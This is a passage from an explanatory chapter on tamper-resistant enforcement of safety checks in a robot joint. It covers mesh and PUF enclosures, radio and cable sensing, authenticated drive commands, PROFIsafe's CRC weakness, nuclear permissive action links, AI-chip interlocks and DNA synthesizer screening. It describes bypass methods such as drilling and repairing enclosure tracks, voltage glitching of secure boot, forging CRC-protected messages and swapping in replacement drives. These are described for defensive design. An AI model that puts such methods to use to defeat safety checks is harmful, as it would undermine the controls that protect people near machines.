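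If the elbow's checker is in such an envelope, an owner who drills towards the attestation key destroys the key, and the regulator's next request gets no valid answer. This makes the copied-key attack much harder. It doesn't prevent the owner from connecting the checker to a dummy load, because the film surrounds only the checker's board.

FIPS 140, the US standard for these devices, has four levels. From the third level up, a device must detect physical attacks and erase its keys, but designs vary widely. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes Amazon's level-three module, which has a metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch, and an IBM level-four module, which has a full mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on securing AI chips, counts only four devices with a level-four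 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so a regulator would have to trust the certification or pay for its own tests.

Tamper detection has failed in cheaper enclosures. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and a colleague used needles to get past it in two payment terminals, which let them read card details and PINs. Staat and colleagues, however, knew of no public attack on a current hardware security module.

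This kind of mesh also needs a battery whenever the main power is off. The battery has to run from the day the device leaves the factory, and if it dies, the keys are lost. IBM specifies the 4765 for operation between 10 and 35 °C. Immler and colleagues report that such modules usually travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration in transit could cause a false alarm. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) add that a battery's small power budget conflicts with sensitive measurement. These conditions are awkward for a robot arm that may spend more than a decade in a factory.

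### Keys generated by the enclosure

Obermaier and Immler prefer enclosures that generate the key themselves. The technique relies on a *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, which is a measurement of tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. The cover that Immler and colleagues built is a flexible circuit board with 16 transmitting and 16 receiving tracks. Each time the device starts, it goes through these steps:

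1. A circuit under the cover checks the tracks for cuts and short circuits.
2. It measures 128 differences in capacitance (the ability to store charge) between pairs of tracks. They typically amount to a few tens of femtofarads, or millionths of a billionth of a farad.
3. It rounds each difference to one of 40 levels.
4. Correction data from the factory repairs the few values that have drifted, and the result is a key.
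5. The key decrypts the device's other secrets, which in the elbow's checker would include the attestation key.

The key doesn't exist while the power is off, so the cover needs no battery. For this reason *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring the approach for AI chips. It adds that the device could keep probing the enclosure after deriving the key.

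A hole 0.3 mm wide always cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving track. The transmitting track contributes to 16 of the 128 values and the receiving track to 8. They share one value, so the hole spoils 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values. Each value contains at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits, which is impractical.

Repairs weaken this protection considerably. In one test, Immler and colleagues drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the tracks with very thin copper wire. They made the attack easier by repairing the inner layer before mounting the cover. Eighteen values were still wrong, leaving an attacker 62 bits to guess, which the researchers no longer considered infeasible. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values were wrong. That left about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer could search quickly if the attacker had the remaining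 measurements. A separate measurement of the total capacitances still showed both repairs clearly. Against a skilled repairer, the cover therefore depends on an alarm circuit as well as on the loss of the key.

The manufacturing statistics come from 115 covers, but the temperature tests used three covers and one circuit board. The covers worked from −20 to 60 °C once the researchers made the rounding coarser, which reduced the information in each value from 5.2 bits to 4.17. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this trade-off a dilemma, since the enclosure must be sensitive to attacks yet tolerate changes in its surroundings.

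Two other properties matter for a robot. The foil is designed to bend only once, during assembly, and bending it back tends to crack the tracks. Even the owner can't open the finished unit for servicing.

### Radio waves inside a cabinet

A foil cover suits a circuit board, but the elbow's drive and its connection to the checker might fill a cabinet. Staat and colleagues protect a whole metal case with two antennas. One transmits across a range of frequencies and the other measures the strength of what arrives. The waves bounce around the case, so a new object changes the pattern. If *h* is the strength at one frequency now and *h*₀ was the strength in the reference measurement, the deviation is

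*d* = 1 − 2*hh*₀/(*h*² + *h*₀²)

*d* is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the strength has halved. The system averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

In the main test, a robot repeatedly pushed a 1 mm thick needle 40 mm into a running server over ten days while the server's workload varied. Staat and colleagues detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, without any false alarms, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5. They chose the detection threshold after the test so that no measurement taken without tampering would exceed it. An installed system would have to fix its threshold beforehand, so its false-alarm rate might be higher.

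The 117 positions also exclude about 50 that the needle could reach but the antennas barely covered. Coverage is also poor near the walls. In an empty box, a needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm inside. The tests used only metal needles, and Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

These tests are demanding because a needle is much smaller than most hardware that could bypass the elbow's checker. A bus adapter or a second drive in the cabinet should produce a stronger signal, although a thin cable along the wall might not. The method also allows repairs, because a technician can open the cabinet, close it and record a new reference. But the owner could also add a bypass and then record the altered cabinet as normal, so recording a new reference would have to require a signature from the regulator or an inspector.

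Moving parts cause more trouble. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested a desktop computer with a finer needle, 0.3 mm thick and 20 mm deep, and a much narrower frequency band. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two electronic settings. They compared random settings with settings tuned while the fan was running to reduce its effect on the signal.

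| Reflector settings | Fan | Threshold set with fan | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | Off | Off | 0% | 25% |
| Tuned | On | Off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | On | 0% | 23% |

Tuning largely removed the fan's effect, but the system still missed about a fifth of the needles. With a 2.4% false-alarm rate, an untampered device would lose its key after about 42 measurements on average if every alarm erased the key and the errors were independent. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these false erasures but give an intruder more time.

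The reflectors also make tampering harder to hide. An attacker with an exact copy of the cabinet could work out how a needle changes the signal and transmit a radio wave that cancels the change. If the device keeps switching between secret reflector settings, the attacker doesn't know which wave to send. At the frequencies where the reflectors had the most influence, fewer than 10% of the simulated attacks succeeded.

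### Reflections in cables and circuit boards

A cable can act as its own sensor. A short electrical pulse travels along it smoothly as long as its impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in the pulse, stays the same. Where the impedance changes from *Z*₀ to *Z*, a fraction of the pulse returns:

*Γ* = (*Z* − *Z*₀)/(*Z* + *Z*₀)

The echo's delay shows where the cable has changed. A pulse travels roughly 20 cm per nanosecond in a typical cable, so an echo that returns after 30 nanoseconds has travelled about 6 metres out and back, from a point about 3 metres away. Together, the small echoes from connectors, bends and imperfections form a fingerprint of the cable.

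If the elbow's bus cable has an impedance of 120 ohms and somebody attaches a 120-ohm device, the impedance at that point falls to 60 ohms and a third of the pulse returns, which is easy to measure. A 12,000-ohm device reflects only 0.5%. Its plug and lead would probably add a larger echo, but a careful attacker could reduce that echo by keeping them short.

Researchers have applied related measurements to circuit boards. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues cite two examples. Xu and others detect probes by measuring changes in the impedance of a board's bus lines. Mosavirik and others measure the impedance of the network that supplies power to a programmable chip, which changes when someone adds a resistor or polishes the chip's package to get at the circuit. Either method could be useful for the elbow's drive, where a new component on the board might let somebody inject commands.

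These measurements cover only the conductors that carry the test signal. Connecting a laptop to a separate service port on the drive doesn't change the bus cable's fingerprint. A spare motor of the same model, connected to the motor cable as a dummy load, could also pass as the original because its echo would be almost the same. The drive's own pulses would drown out a weak test pulse on the motor cable, so the sensor would have to wait until the motor was off. Cables in an arm also bend with every movement, which changes the spacing of their conductors and therefore the fingerprint. A reference taken in the same posture would give the fairest comparison, but the fingerprint would still drift as the cable wore.

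### A sealed room that answers questions

The methods described so far need a trustworthy monitor inside the machine to take the measurement and sign the result. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues remove that requirement in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023). They designed their system to inspect stored nuclear warheads, where the host and the inspector distrust each other, and tested it in a 6-metre-long steel container holding empty drums.

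The container held two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. Each combination of mirror angles produces a different radio pattern. In one visit, the inspector measures the patterns for a random selection of combinations, keeps the list secret and has the room sealed. Later the inspector sends one of these combinations over the network, and the host has to set the mirrors and return the measured pattern within a short time. The inspector accepts a pattern close to the original and never uses that combination again. The inspector also sends combinations that were never measured, so the host can't learn which answers the inspector can check.

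The system detected a drum that had moved by about 1 mm, and its answers remained usable during four weeks of measurements. The host has no secret key on site to steal, but it could try to use machine learning to predict the room's answers. The best neural network still failed after training on about a million measurements. From the trend, Tobisch and colleagues estimated that it would need about 11 million measurements, or eight weeks of continuous measuring, to defeat 20 mirrors. That estimate assumes that better networks would improve the trend only by a constant factor. More mirrors would make the attack harder.

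This system is poorly suited to a factory cell, because people walk through it and workpieces come and go. The arm could return to a fixed parking position for each test, but everything else in the cell would also have to be within about a millimetre of its original place. A closed drive cabinet would suit the system better. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest combining their reflector panel with this kind of questioning, so that the regulator could choose the reflector settings and compare the pattern directly. They leave open whether the answers would be hard enough to predict.

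### What can be enclosed in a robot joint

The easiest part of the elbow to protect is the connection between the checker and the drive. If both are in one sealed unit, nobody can plug a laptop into the bus between them without opening the unit. The unit must also have no other input that the drive obeys, such as a service port.

It is probably best to put the motor, brake and angle sensor in the same housing as the checker, though each joint would then need its own checker. The only cables entering the joint would carry requests from the AI controller and power from the supply. These cables can flex, wear out or have any number of extra devices attached, because neither a request nor raw power can turn the motor without the checker's approval.

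| Part of the joint | Possible protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, drive and bus | Mesh or radio sensing in a sealed unit | Cooling and repairs |
| Motor cable | Inside the housing, or tested with pulses while the motor is off | If outside, an identical spare motor |
| Motor, brake and angle sensor | Inside the same housing | Heat, vibration and moving parts |
| Output shaft | None that covers both sides | The owner can detach the forearm and move it with another motor |
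| Power supply | Unnecessary if the drive is inside the housing | A power cut, which is safe if the joint is fail-closed |

Heat is a serious obstacle. The cover that Immler and colleagues made passed tests up to 60 °C, but the windings of a heavily loaded motor can get much hotter. The housing has to carry this heat away through its walls, because any ventilation hole would also let in a probe. A thermal barrier between the motor and the electronics would help, but it would make the joint larger.

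Vibration and movement also affect the sensors. If a fan can cause false alarms in 83% of measurements, a rotor and gearbox presumably could too. The device could take its most sensitive measurements only when the motor is stationary and the brake is on. A permanent bypass would still be there at the next measurement, but one that somebody connected and removed between stops might not be.

The shaft has to leave the housing for the joint to do any work, and a mesh can't cross the gap between a rotating part and a fixed one without a sliding contact. More importantly, no enclosure around the motor can detect what the shaft is attached to, so the owner could still detach the forearm and move it with another motor, as in the dummy-load attack.

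Tamper detection also complicates repairs. With a mesh or a PUF-based cover, the whole joint has to be swapped out and sent back to the maker, even if only a bearing is worn. This is affordable if the parts that wear fastest are outside the seal. With radio sensing, a local technician can do the repair, but someone independent then has to confirm the new reference measurement.

### Passive seals

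Many connections will stay outside any electronic enclosure, including the bolts between the shaft and the forearm. An inspector can put passive seals on these, such as numbered tape or a wire loop that has to break before the joint can be separated. Seals are cheap and need no power, but they can't send a report, so somebody has to check them.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested commercial seals and found that people could defeat them quickly with simple tools. A seal fails if someone can remove and restore it, or replace it with a copy, without leaving traces an inspector would notice. Expensive technology does not guarantee a secure seal. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, opens with Johnston's remark that the careful thinking behind a security device is "inversely proportional to the amount of high-technology it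 uses".

A seal with random features is harder to copy. Immler and colleagues mention resin with a random mix of particles, which an inspector could compare with an earlier record. This works only if the inspector has a good record and makes the comparison at every inspection.

Remote video would replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections of data centres as a follow-up to visits in person, much as nuclear inspectors use cameras in tamper-indicating containers. It describes them as less robust than visits and recommends adding active physical measurements, because anyone cheating would then have to fool several independent systems. For the elbow, an inspector might ask the owner to point a camera at each seal while the joint's enclosure responds to a fresh challenge, though the owner would still control the camera.

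### Can tamper detection be proved complete?

Every sensor described above has a known blind spot and perhaps unknown ones. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace this uncertainty with "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack". They imagine a device with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields. A precise contract would state when the device must warn other devices and when it must erase its secrets. Actuators might also contain fuses that disable them after tampering. This matters for the elbow because erasing a key doesn't stop a motor that somebody has already connected to another drive. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger such fuses to disable machines.

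Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing, or even that a short circuit or a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says that having a world model and a safety specification doesn't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing possible attacks and asking why each would or wouldn't work. He still supports formal verification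 as part of a broader set of methods.

For the cover with the PUF, geometry can prove that every 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one track of each kind. That doesn't mean every such hole makes the key unrecoverable, because an attacker can repair the tracks with copper wire, and the geometric model doesn't include repairs. Similarly, a valid proof could have shown that the Armatix pistol's electronics never released the lock without authorisation, but it would not have covered an attacker releasing the lock with magnets.

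The defence of guaranteed safe AI is that a model can be inexact if it errs on the safe side, as the claim about the elbow's brake does. This is harder to apply to claims about an attacker, because there is no obvious safety margin to add to the claim that nobody can reconnect a cut track.

Omohundro replies in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a list of research projects by Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024). He agrees that a formal security claim is always relative to a class of attackers. For the most critical systems, he would choose the class of all agents that obey the laws of physics. He also accepts that an attacker may act at a deeper physical level than a model describes. For example, a mechanical engineer's model of a steel beam is of little use if somebody altered the steel during manufacture. He answers that the formal models must include the ways their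 assumptions could fail. He regards engineers' existing rules as quite formal and expects AI to do most of the remaining work.

This reply answers part of the objection. A written class of attackers is easier to criticise than an informal assurance, because a regulator who reads that a cover resists 0.3 mm holes can ask about repairs. But covering every agent that obeys the laws of physics requires a model of the device that includes every relevant physical effect, and the proof alone can't show that the model is complete.

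In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that are millions of lines long, so the main difficulty is now building a correct model of the physical device and of what people can do to it. This takes experiments such as drilling holes, repairing them and measuring what changes. AI may speed up those experiments, but someone still has to perform them on real hardware.

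### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Omohundro suggests physically separating the part that reads the key's shape from the part that checks it. In ordinary locks both happen in the same place, which gives a lockpicker information about the correct key.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apparently Goldhaber, accepted. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000, on these terms:

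- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a lock that can't be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds loses if credible attempts fail and wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts may study it beforehand.
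- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

The two sides left disputes to the team that runs the forum LessWrong, partly because "picking" is hard to define. One commenter asked whether the term would include using a key-shaped tool with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. Specifying a tamper-proof enclosure poses the same problem for a much more complex device.

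At these odds, the person backing the lock breaks even with a one-in-eleven chance of success, or about 9%. That person later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede, since AI might still speed up the work. The discussion recorded no settlement as of July 2026. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless somebody has verified a design and made three copies by 31 December 2026. If nobody has tried by then, the result will be better evidence of how little effort has gone into physical models than of whether such a lock is possible.

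## Can the check be built into the actuator so that removing it stops the motion?

An enclosure can erase the checker's key when somebody breaks in, but anyone who connects another drive can still turn the motor. A different approach is to design the elbow joint so that removing the checker stops it from moving.

How well this works depends on what the checker contributes. If it only closes a switch in the drive's power cable when it approves a movement, someone can bridge the switch with a piece of wire, and the elbow will work as well as before but without the 90-degree limit. If the checker instead produces something complicated that the motor needs from moment to moment, removing it leaves a joint that can't move until somebody builds a substitute.

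### A drive that verifies its commands

The simplest improvement is a drive that rejects any command not proven to come from an attested checker. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for dangerous equipment, with the drive as the relying party. They name two ways to deliver the verdict on the checker. In the *background-check model*, the drive would forward the checker's evidence to the regulator's server and wait for the verdict. In the *passport model*, the checker gets a signed verdict from the server and presents it to the drive. The passport model probably suits a factory better, because the drive needs no internet connection and the verdict can carry an expiry date.

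The checker doesn't have to attest again for every command. Once the drive has accepted the verdict, the two can agree on a secret session key *s*, and each speed command then carries a counter and a tag:

tag = HMAC*ₛ*(counter ‖ speed)

The drive calculates the tag itself and ignores the command if the tags differ or the counter hasn't increased. A laptop on the bus doesn't have *s*, so it can't command the elbow, and a recording of an old command fails because its counter is out of date. This would stop the kind of forged message that thieves used on the RAV4.

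The drive's processor can switch the power transistors whether or not it has verified anything, so an owner can remove the check by loading different firmware. The drive therefore needs secure boot, which allows it to run only firmware signed by its maker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of a common physical weakness in secure boot: disturbing a chip's supply voltage at the moment it checks a signature can make a failed check count as passed. Chip designers often respond by repeating the check and looking for inconsistent results. Any check that ends in a yes or a no has the same weakness, because an attacker can change the answer without breaking the cryptography.

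### Safety protocols and safe torque off

Many industrial drives already have an input, called *safe torque off*, that stops the drive from powering the motor when approval is missing. While a voltage is present at this input, the drive can switch its transistors. When the voltage disappears, a separate circuit blocks the switching, and the motor gets no current that could turn it. A brake still has to stop the joint, because an unpowered motor coasts. The input is fail-closed, since a broken wire has the same effect as a stop command. But it needs only a steady voltage, so anyone with access to the terminals can bypass the check by connecting a suitable power supply.

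In larger installations, the stop command travels over a network. PROFIsafe is a widely used protocol for this purpose. ManualsLib's *PROFIsafe description* documents a safety module that receives PROFIsafe messages, each with a bit that can order the module to switch to fail-safe values. As PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution* explains, the protocol combines four measures:

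- The sender and receiver each count messages with a 24-bit counter. The count isn't in the message, but both sides include it when they calculate the checksum, so a lost, repeated or misplaced message fails the check.
- The receiver restarts a watchdog timer whenever a valid new message arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver goes into its safe state.
- Each connection has a codename that is unique on the network. It also goes into the checksum, so a message meant for another device fails.
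- The checksum, 24 or 32 bits long, reveals corrupted data.

After an error, the protocol replaces the normal values with zeros, which cut the power. A person usually has to acknowledge the fault before the machine restarts. OPC UA Safety, a newer protocol from the OPC Foundation, also has a watchdog.

The watchdog's timeout affects whether the elbow stays within its 90-degree limit. Suppose the checker goes silent just after approving 30 degrees per second at 80 degrees. The elbow keeps turning at that speed until the watchdog runs out, and then needs 7.5 degrees to stop. The watchdog must therefore run out within 2.5 degrees of travel, or 83 milliseconds. With a 100-millisecond watchdog, the elbow would stop at 90.5 degrees. The checker's original calculation allowed for only 10 milliseconds, so its formula has to include the watchdog time as well.

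PROFIsafe is very reliable against accidental errors. At the second-highest of the four safety levels in the relevant standard, a complete safety function may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours. PROFIsafe may account for at most 1% of those failures, or one undetected dangerous error in about 114,000 years. But this figure covers faults and interference, not attacks. PROFINET University's *PROFIsafe Profile* defines even the error it calls "masquerade" as a malfunction that causes a device to mix up safety messages and ordinary ones.

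The checksum shows why the difference matters. It is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC: the remainder from dividing the message, treated as a long polynomial, by a fixed polynomial that anyone can look up. A randomly scrambled message has about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching a 24-bit checksum. An attacker doesn't need that luck, because a CRC in its basic form obeys a simple rule for messages of equal length:

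CRC(*m* ⊕ *d*) = CRC(*m*) ⊕ CRC(*d*)

Here *m* is the original message, *d* marks the bits to change, and ⊕ flips those bits. The attacker can therefore calculate the change in the checksum from *d* alone. The hidden counter and codename offer no protection, because they stay the same and cancel out. HMAC has no such rule, and nobody can calculate its tag without the key. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the protocol's industry body, addressed the problem of attackers in a white paper, *Security Extensions for PROFINET* (2019), which concerns the network that carries many PROFIsafe messages.

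A sensible drive for the elbow would use a watchdog and fail-safe values to protect against accidents, and a keyed tag to protect against attacks.

### Supplying what the motor needs

The elbow's motor has three windings, and it turns only if the drive switches current between them in step with the rotor's angle, thousands of times a second. If the checker is built into the drive and generates these switching signals itself, removing it leaves the transistors off, so the drive can't turn the motor. There is also no separate approval wire that someone could bridge to bypass the check.

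This would make the checker more complex, because its short program would also have to run a fast control loop, giving reviewers more code to analyse. Putting the control loop in a separate chip that the checker switches on and off would avoid this, but then the checker would be a gate again.

The switching signals also aren't secret. Any maker of motor controllers knows how to generate them, so the owner could connect an ordinary controller to the same transistors. To make a substitute harder to find, the checker could hold information that only this joint needs. One candidate is the offset between the zero of the shaft sensor and the position of the rotor's magnets. If the drive's value is wrong by an angle *θ* (counting one complete north-south pattern of magnets as 360 degrees), the same current produces less torque:

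*T* = *T*₀ cos *θ*

An error of 60 degrees halves the torque, and an error of 90 degrees eliminates it. But technicians routinely measure this offset when they install a motor, so an owner could soon recover it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a similar idea for AI chips. The chip would need firmware, or coefficients tuned to that particular chip, which it could decrypt only with a key derived from an intact enclosure. Firmware is much harder to reconstruct than a motor's offset. However, a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device that uses it, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Coefficients that differ from chip to chip avoid this problem if they are difficult to measure again.

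The checker also can't take back a stored secret, such as the drive's calibration, once the drive has loaded it, so anyone who captures the working memory no longer needs the checker. Switching signals are better in this respect because they depend on the rotor's current position, so nobody can copy them in advance.

For a few rules, a mechanical limit may work better than any of this. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues for physically enforced safety bounds that don't depend on the state of the software. A steel stop at 90 degrees would be such a bound for the elbow. If the stop was strong enough, it would hold even if somebody connected a second drive. But it couldn't respond to a person walking past, and an owner could remove it with a spanner.

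### One package for the checker and the power stage

If the checker generates the switching signals but sits on a different chip from the transistors, an owner can cut the tracks between them and connect another controller. Putting both in one package makes those connections much harder to reach.

Designers of safeguards for AI chips have examined this choice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the rest of the world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could verify claims about how the chip has been used and optionally enforce rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of a series that ARIA commissioned, develops a version called an *interlock*. Data and instructions can enter the chip only through the interlock, so it doesn't have to rely on what happens inside the chip.

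An interlock could be a block on the AI chip itself, a small chip beside it, part of the chip's memory, or a separate network component. Tampering with a block on the chip would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. The manufacturer would also print the block with the rest of the circuit, so a smuggler couldn't divert chips before somebody added the check. But the manufacturer has to cooperate, and the report estimates that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. A modified network controller could be ready sooner and fit existing machines, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily.

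The interlock can also encrypt the data that a chip sends to its neighbours, so that a chip without its interlock would be unable to read what the others send. This matters because training a large model takes many chips working together. By a rough estimate, encrypting the traffic on an NVIDIA H100's fast links to other chips would use about 3% of its computing power, while encrypting all traffic to its memory would use about 11%.

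A motor can't be protected this way, because its current can't be encrypted so that only an approved source can turn the shaft. Housing the elbow's checker and transistors in one package protects the connection between them, but not the motor cable, which starts at the package's three terminals.

### Permissive action links

The best-known locks that are supposed to be impossible to bypass are the *permissive action links* (PALs) on nuclear weapons, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Bellovin (2004), a computer-security researcher, lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those PALs are meant to stop. Allies were the original concern, because the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in other NATO countries. Bellovin's slides quote a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering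 the patient from the wrong end".

Engineers attached the first PALs to a weapon's electrical circuits but soon realised that people could wire around them, so they buried later versions deep inside the weapon. Recent designs also have a protective skin around the PAL or the whole weapon, and penetrating it causes irreparable damage. Scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, had started from this principle in 1961. They made the weapon unusable if somebody interfered with it, rather than trying to build an indestructible lock. Entering too many wrong codes also makes the weapon unusable, and it has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

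Much about PALs is still classified, but public information suggests that they interrupt the arming circuits from behind a protective barrier. If so, the lock is basically a gate, and its strength comes from what happens when someone tries to reach it. Bellovin's *Open-source PAL* similarly argues that a circuit that prevents arming is easy to build, but that making it resist attack with high assurance is hard and depends heavily on the weapon's design. Some outsiders have guessed that the code decrypts information the weapon needs to work, which would make the PAL similar to a checker that supplies calibration data, but no public evidence supports this.

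Nuclear weapons engineers also treat accidents and attacks as separate problems, as the elbow's drive should. Weapons have a safety device that responds only to a "unique signal", a pattern that faults or fires are extremely unlikely to produce. Its principles are public because it doesn't have to stop someone who knows the pattern, unlike PALs, which remain secret.

The main lesson for the elbow's designer is that a gate can be good enough if reaching it ruins the machine. This approach works for a nuclear weapon, but partly because hardly anyone could replace what the PAL protects. Someone able to rebuild the weapon without its lock could already nearly build one from scratch.

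### What would the owner have to replace?

An owner who wants an elbow without a checker has three options. The owner can defeat the check, at cost *B*. Another option is to replace everything downstream of the check, at cost *R*, and the last is to buy a different machine that never had a check, at cost *U*. Since the owner can choose the cheapest, the protection is worth at most

min(*B*, *R*, *U*)

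Better engineering of the check raises *B*, but beyond the level of *R* or *U* this achieves nothing.

| Device | Location of the check | What the owner must replace | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Separate checker with an ordinary drive | Nothing, because a second cable to the drive is enough | Trivial |
| Elbow | In the drive's firmware | The drive | Ordinary purchase |
| Elbow | In one package with the transistors | The package or the whole drive | Ordinary purchase |
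| Elbow | In a sealed unit with the drive and motor | The drive and motor | Ordinary purchases and mechanical work |
| AI chip | On the chip | The chip | Few manufacturers in the world |
| Nuclear weapon | Deep inside the weapon | Much of the weapon | Beyond almost everyone |

Moving the elbow's check from the drive's firmware into a package with the transistors makes it much harder to defeat, but the owner can get around either version by buying another drive. Many manufacturers sell drives, and technicians routinely set them up for unfamiliar motors. If the package also enclosed the motor, the owner would also have to buy a motor and fit it to the forearm. This may deter an owner who wants to save a few seconds per task, but probably not one with a valuable or malicious use for the arm.

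Replacing the drive also makes a cuckoo attack possible again, because the checker and the original drive can both attest from a workbench while the replacement moves the arm. If both drives are cheap, the regulator needs another way to learn which one is moving the arm.

### Benchtop DNA synthesizers

A DNA synthesizer is harder to rebuild than a robot joint. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes a typical machine as two modules connected by an external interface. A computer runs the user interface and the software that screens for dangerous sequences. A liquid handler draws on a supply of nucleotides, enzymes and water, and its microcontroller coordinates the motors, temperature chambers, sensors and dispensers. On some laboratory machines, the computer is a separate unit that the user can disconnect.

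Screening software on that computer sits between the user's job and the liquid handler, much as a separate checker sits in front of an ordinary drive. Omohundro's requirement that the security hardware be part of the machine's core operation suggests that the check would be better placed in the liquid handler's microcontroller. The microcontroller would run only jobs with a valid signature, and an owner who replaced it would have to reproduce the timing, temperatures and volumes that make the chemistry work.

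Newer designs could make substitution even harder. Some move reagents through channels a few micrometres wide on a sealed chip, and others move tiny droplets with electric fields. IFP expects both to be much harder to interfere with than a conventional liquid handler. These machines are also expensive. DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200, which makes strands of up to 120 bases, cost $292,000 in IFP's 2024 survey. Forecasters expected the cheapest machine able to make 5,000 base pairs to cost about $190,000 in 2030.

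IFP's most skilled category of attacker has a budget of up to $100,000. That is too little to replace the machine at these prices, so *B* would be the limit instead of *R*. IFP suggests *B* may be low at first, since it thinks early safeguards are unlikely to stop an advanced attacker with persistent access to the machine.

Reagents offer a second point of control. IFP describes the STX-200 as effectively a modified liquid handler with proprietary reagents, which suggests that its chemistry may be harder to replace than its mechanics. US guidance at the time, as summarised by the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, asked manufacturers to sell such reagents only to legitimate customers, and this applied even to customers whom nobody had screened when they acquired their machines. IFP also proposes tracking reagents through the supply chain, as the United States does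 with medicines. A synthesizer stops when its reagents run out, unlike a motor, which needs only electricity, so a supplier can still withhold reagents years after selling the machine.

A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires benchtop synthesizers to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only recipients of federal life-sciences funding. It allows limited offline use under conditions that the National Institute of Standards and Technology must verify. IFP says that SecureDNA, a screening service, has already implemented a check that works on machines with no network connection. A central server screens the order and issues a digital certificate for that sequence, and someone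 then carries the permission to the machine on a hardware token.

The cost of an alternative machine, *U*, remains a problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warns that the US policy on synthetic DNA applies only to new synthesizers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Many older machines are still in use, and the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them. Even a perfect lock on new machines deters misuse only as much as the price and trouble of getting an old one, at least for work that an old one can do. Buying back old machines could therefore add more protection than improving the lock further.

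### Repairs and spare parts

A machine that depends on its checker also stops when the checker fails. If the elbow's drive burns out, a technician can't just fit a new one, because the checker and the new drive don't share a key until somebody authorises the pairing. If only the manufacturer can do so, it controls the market for repairs, and its customers' arms may become useless if it goes out of business. If any technician can do it, a technician can also pair the checker with a drive whose firmware ignores the tags. Requiring a regulator's signature on each pairing would avoid both problems, but a production line might have to wait for it, so operators could keep a few authorised spare drives.

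*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that such safeguards should add no more than roughly 1–2% to the cost of a data centre in typical cases, 5% if regulation demands them, and 20% with high-level support. If similar limits applied to individual devices, those that are easiest to replace would have the smallest budgets for protection. At 5%, the budget would be $14,600 for a $292,000 synthesizer but $50 for a $1,000 drive, including any secure chip and the labour of managing its keys.

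### False stops and dangerous stops

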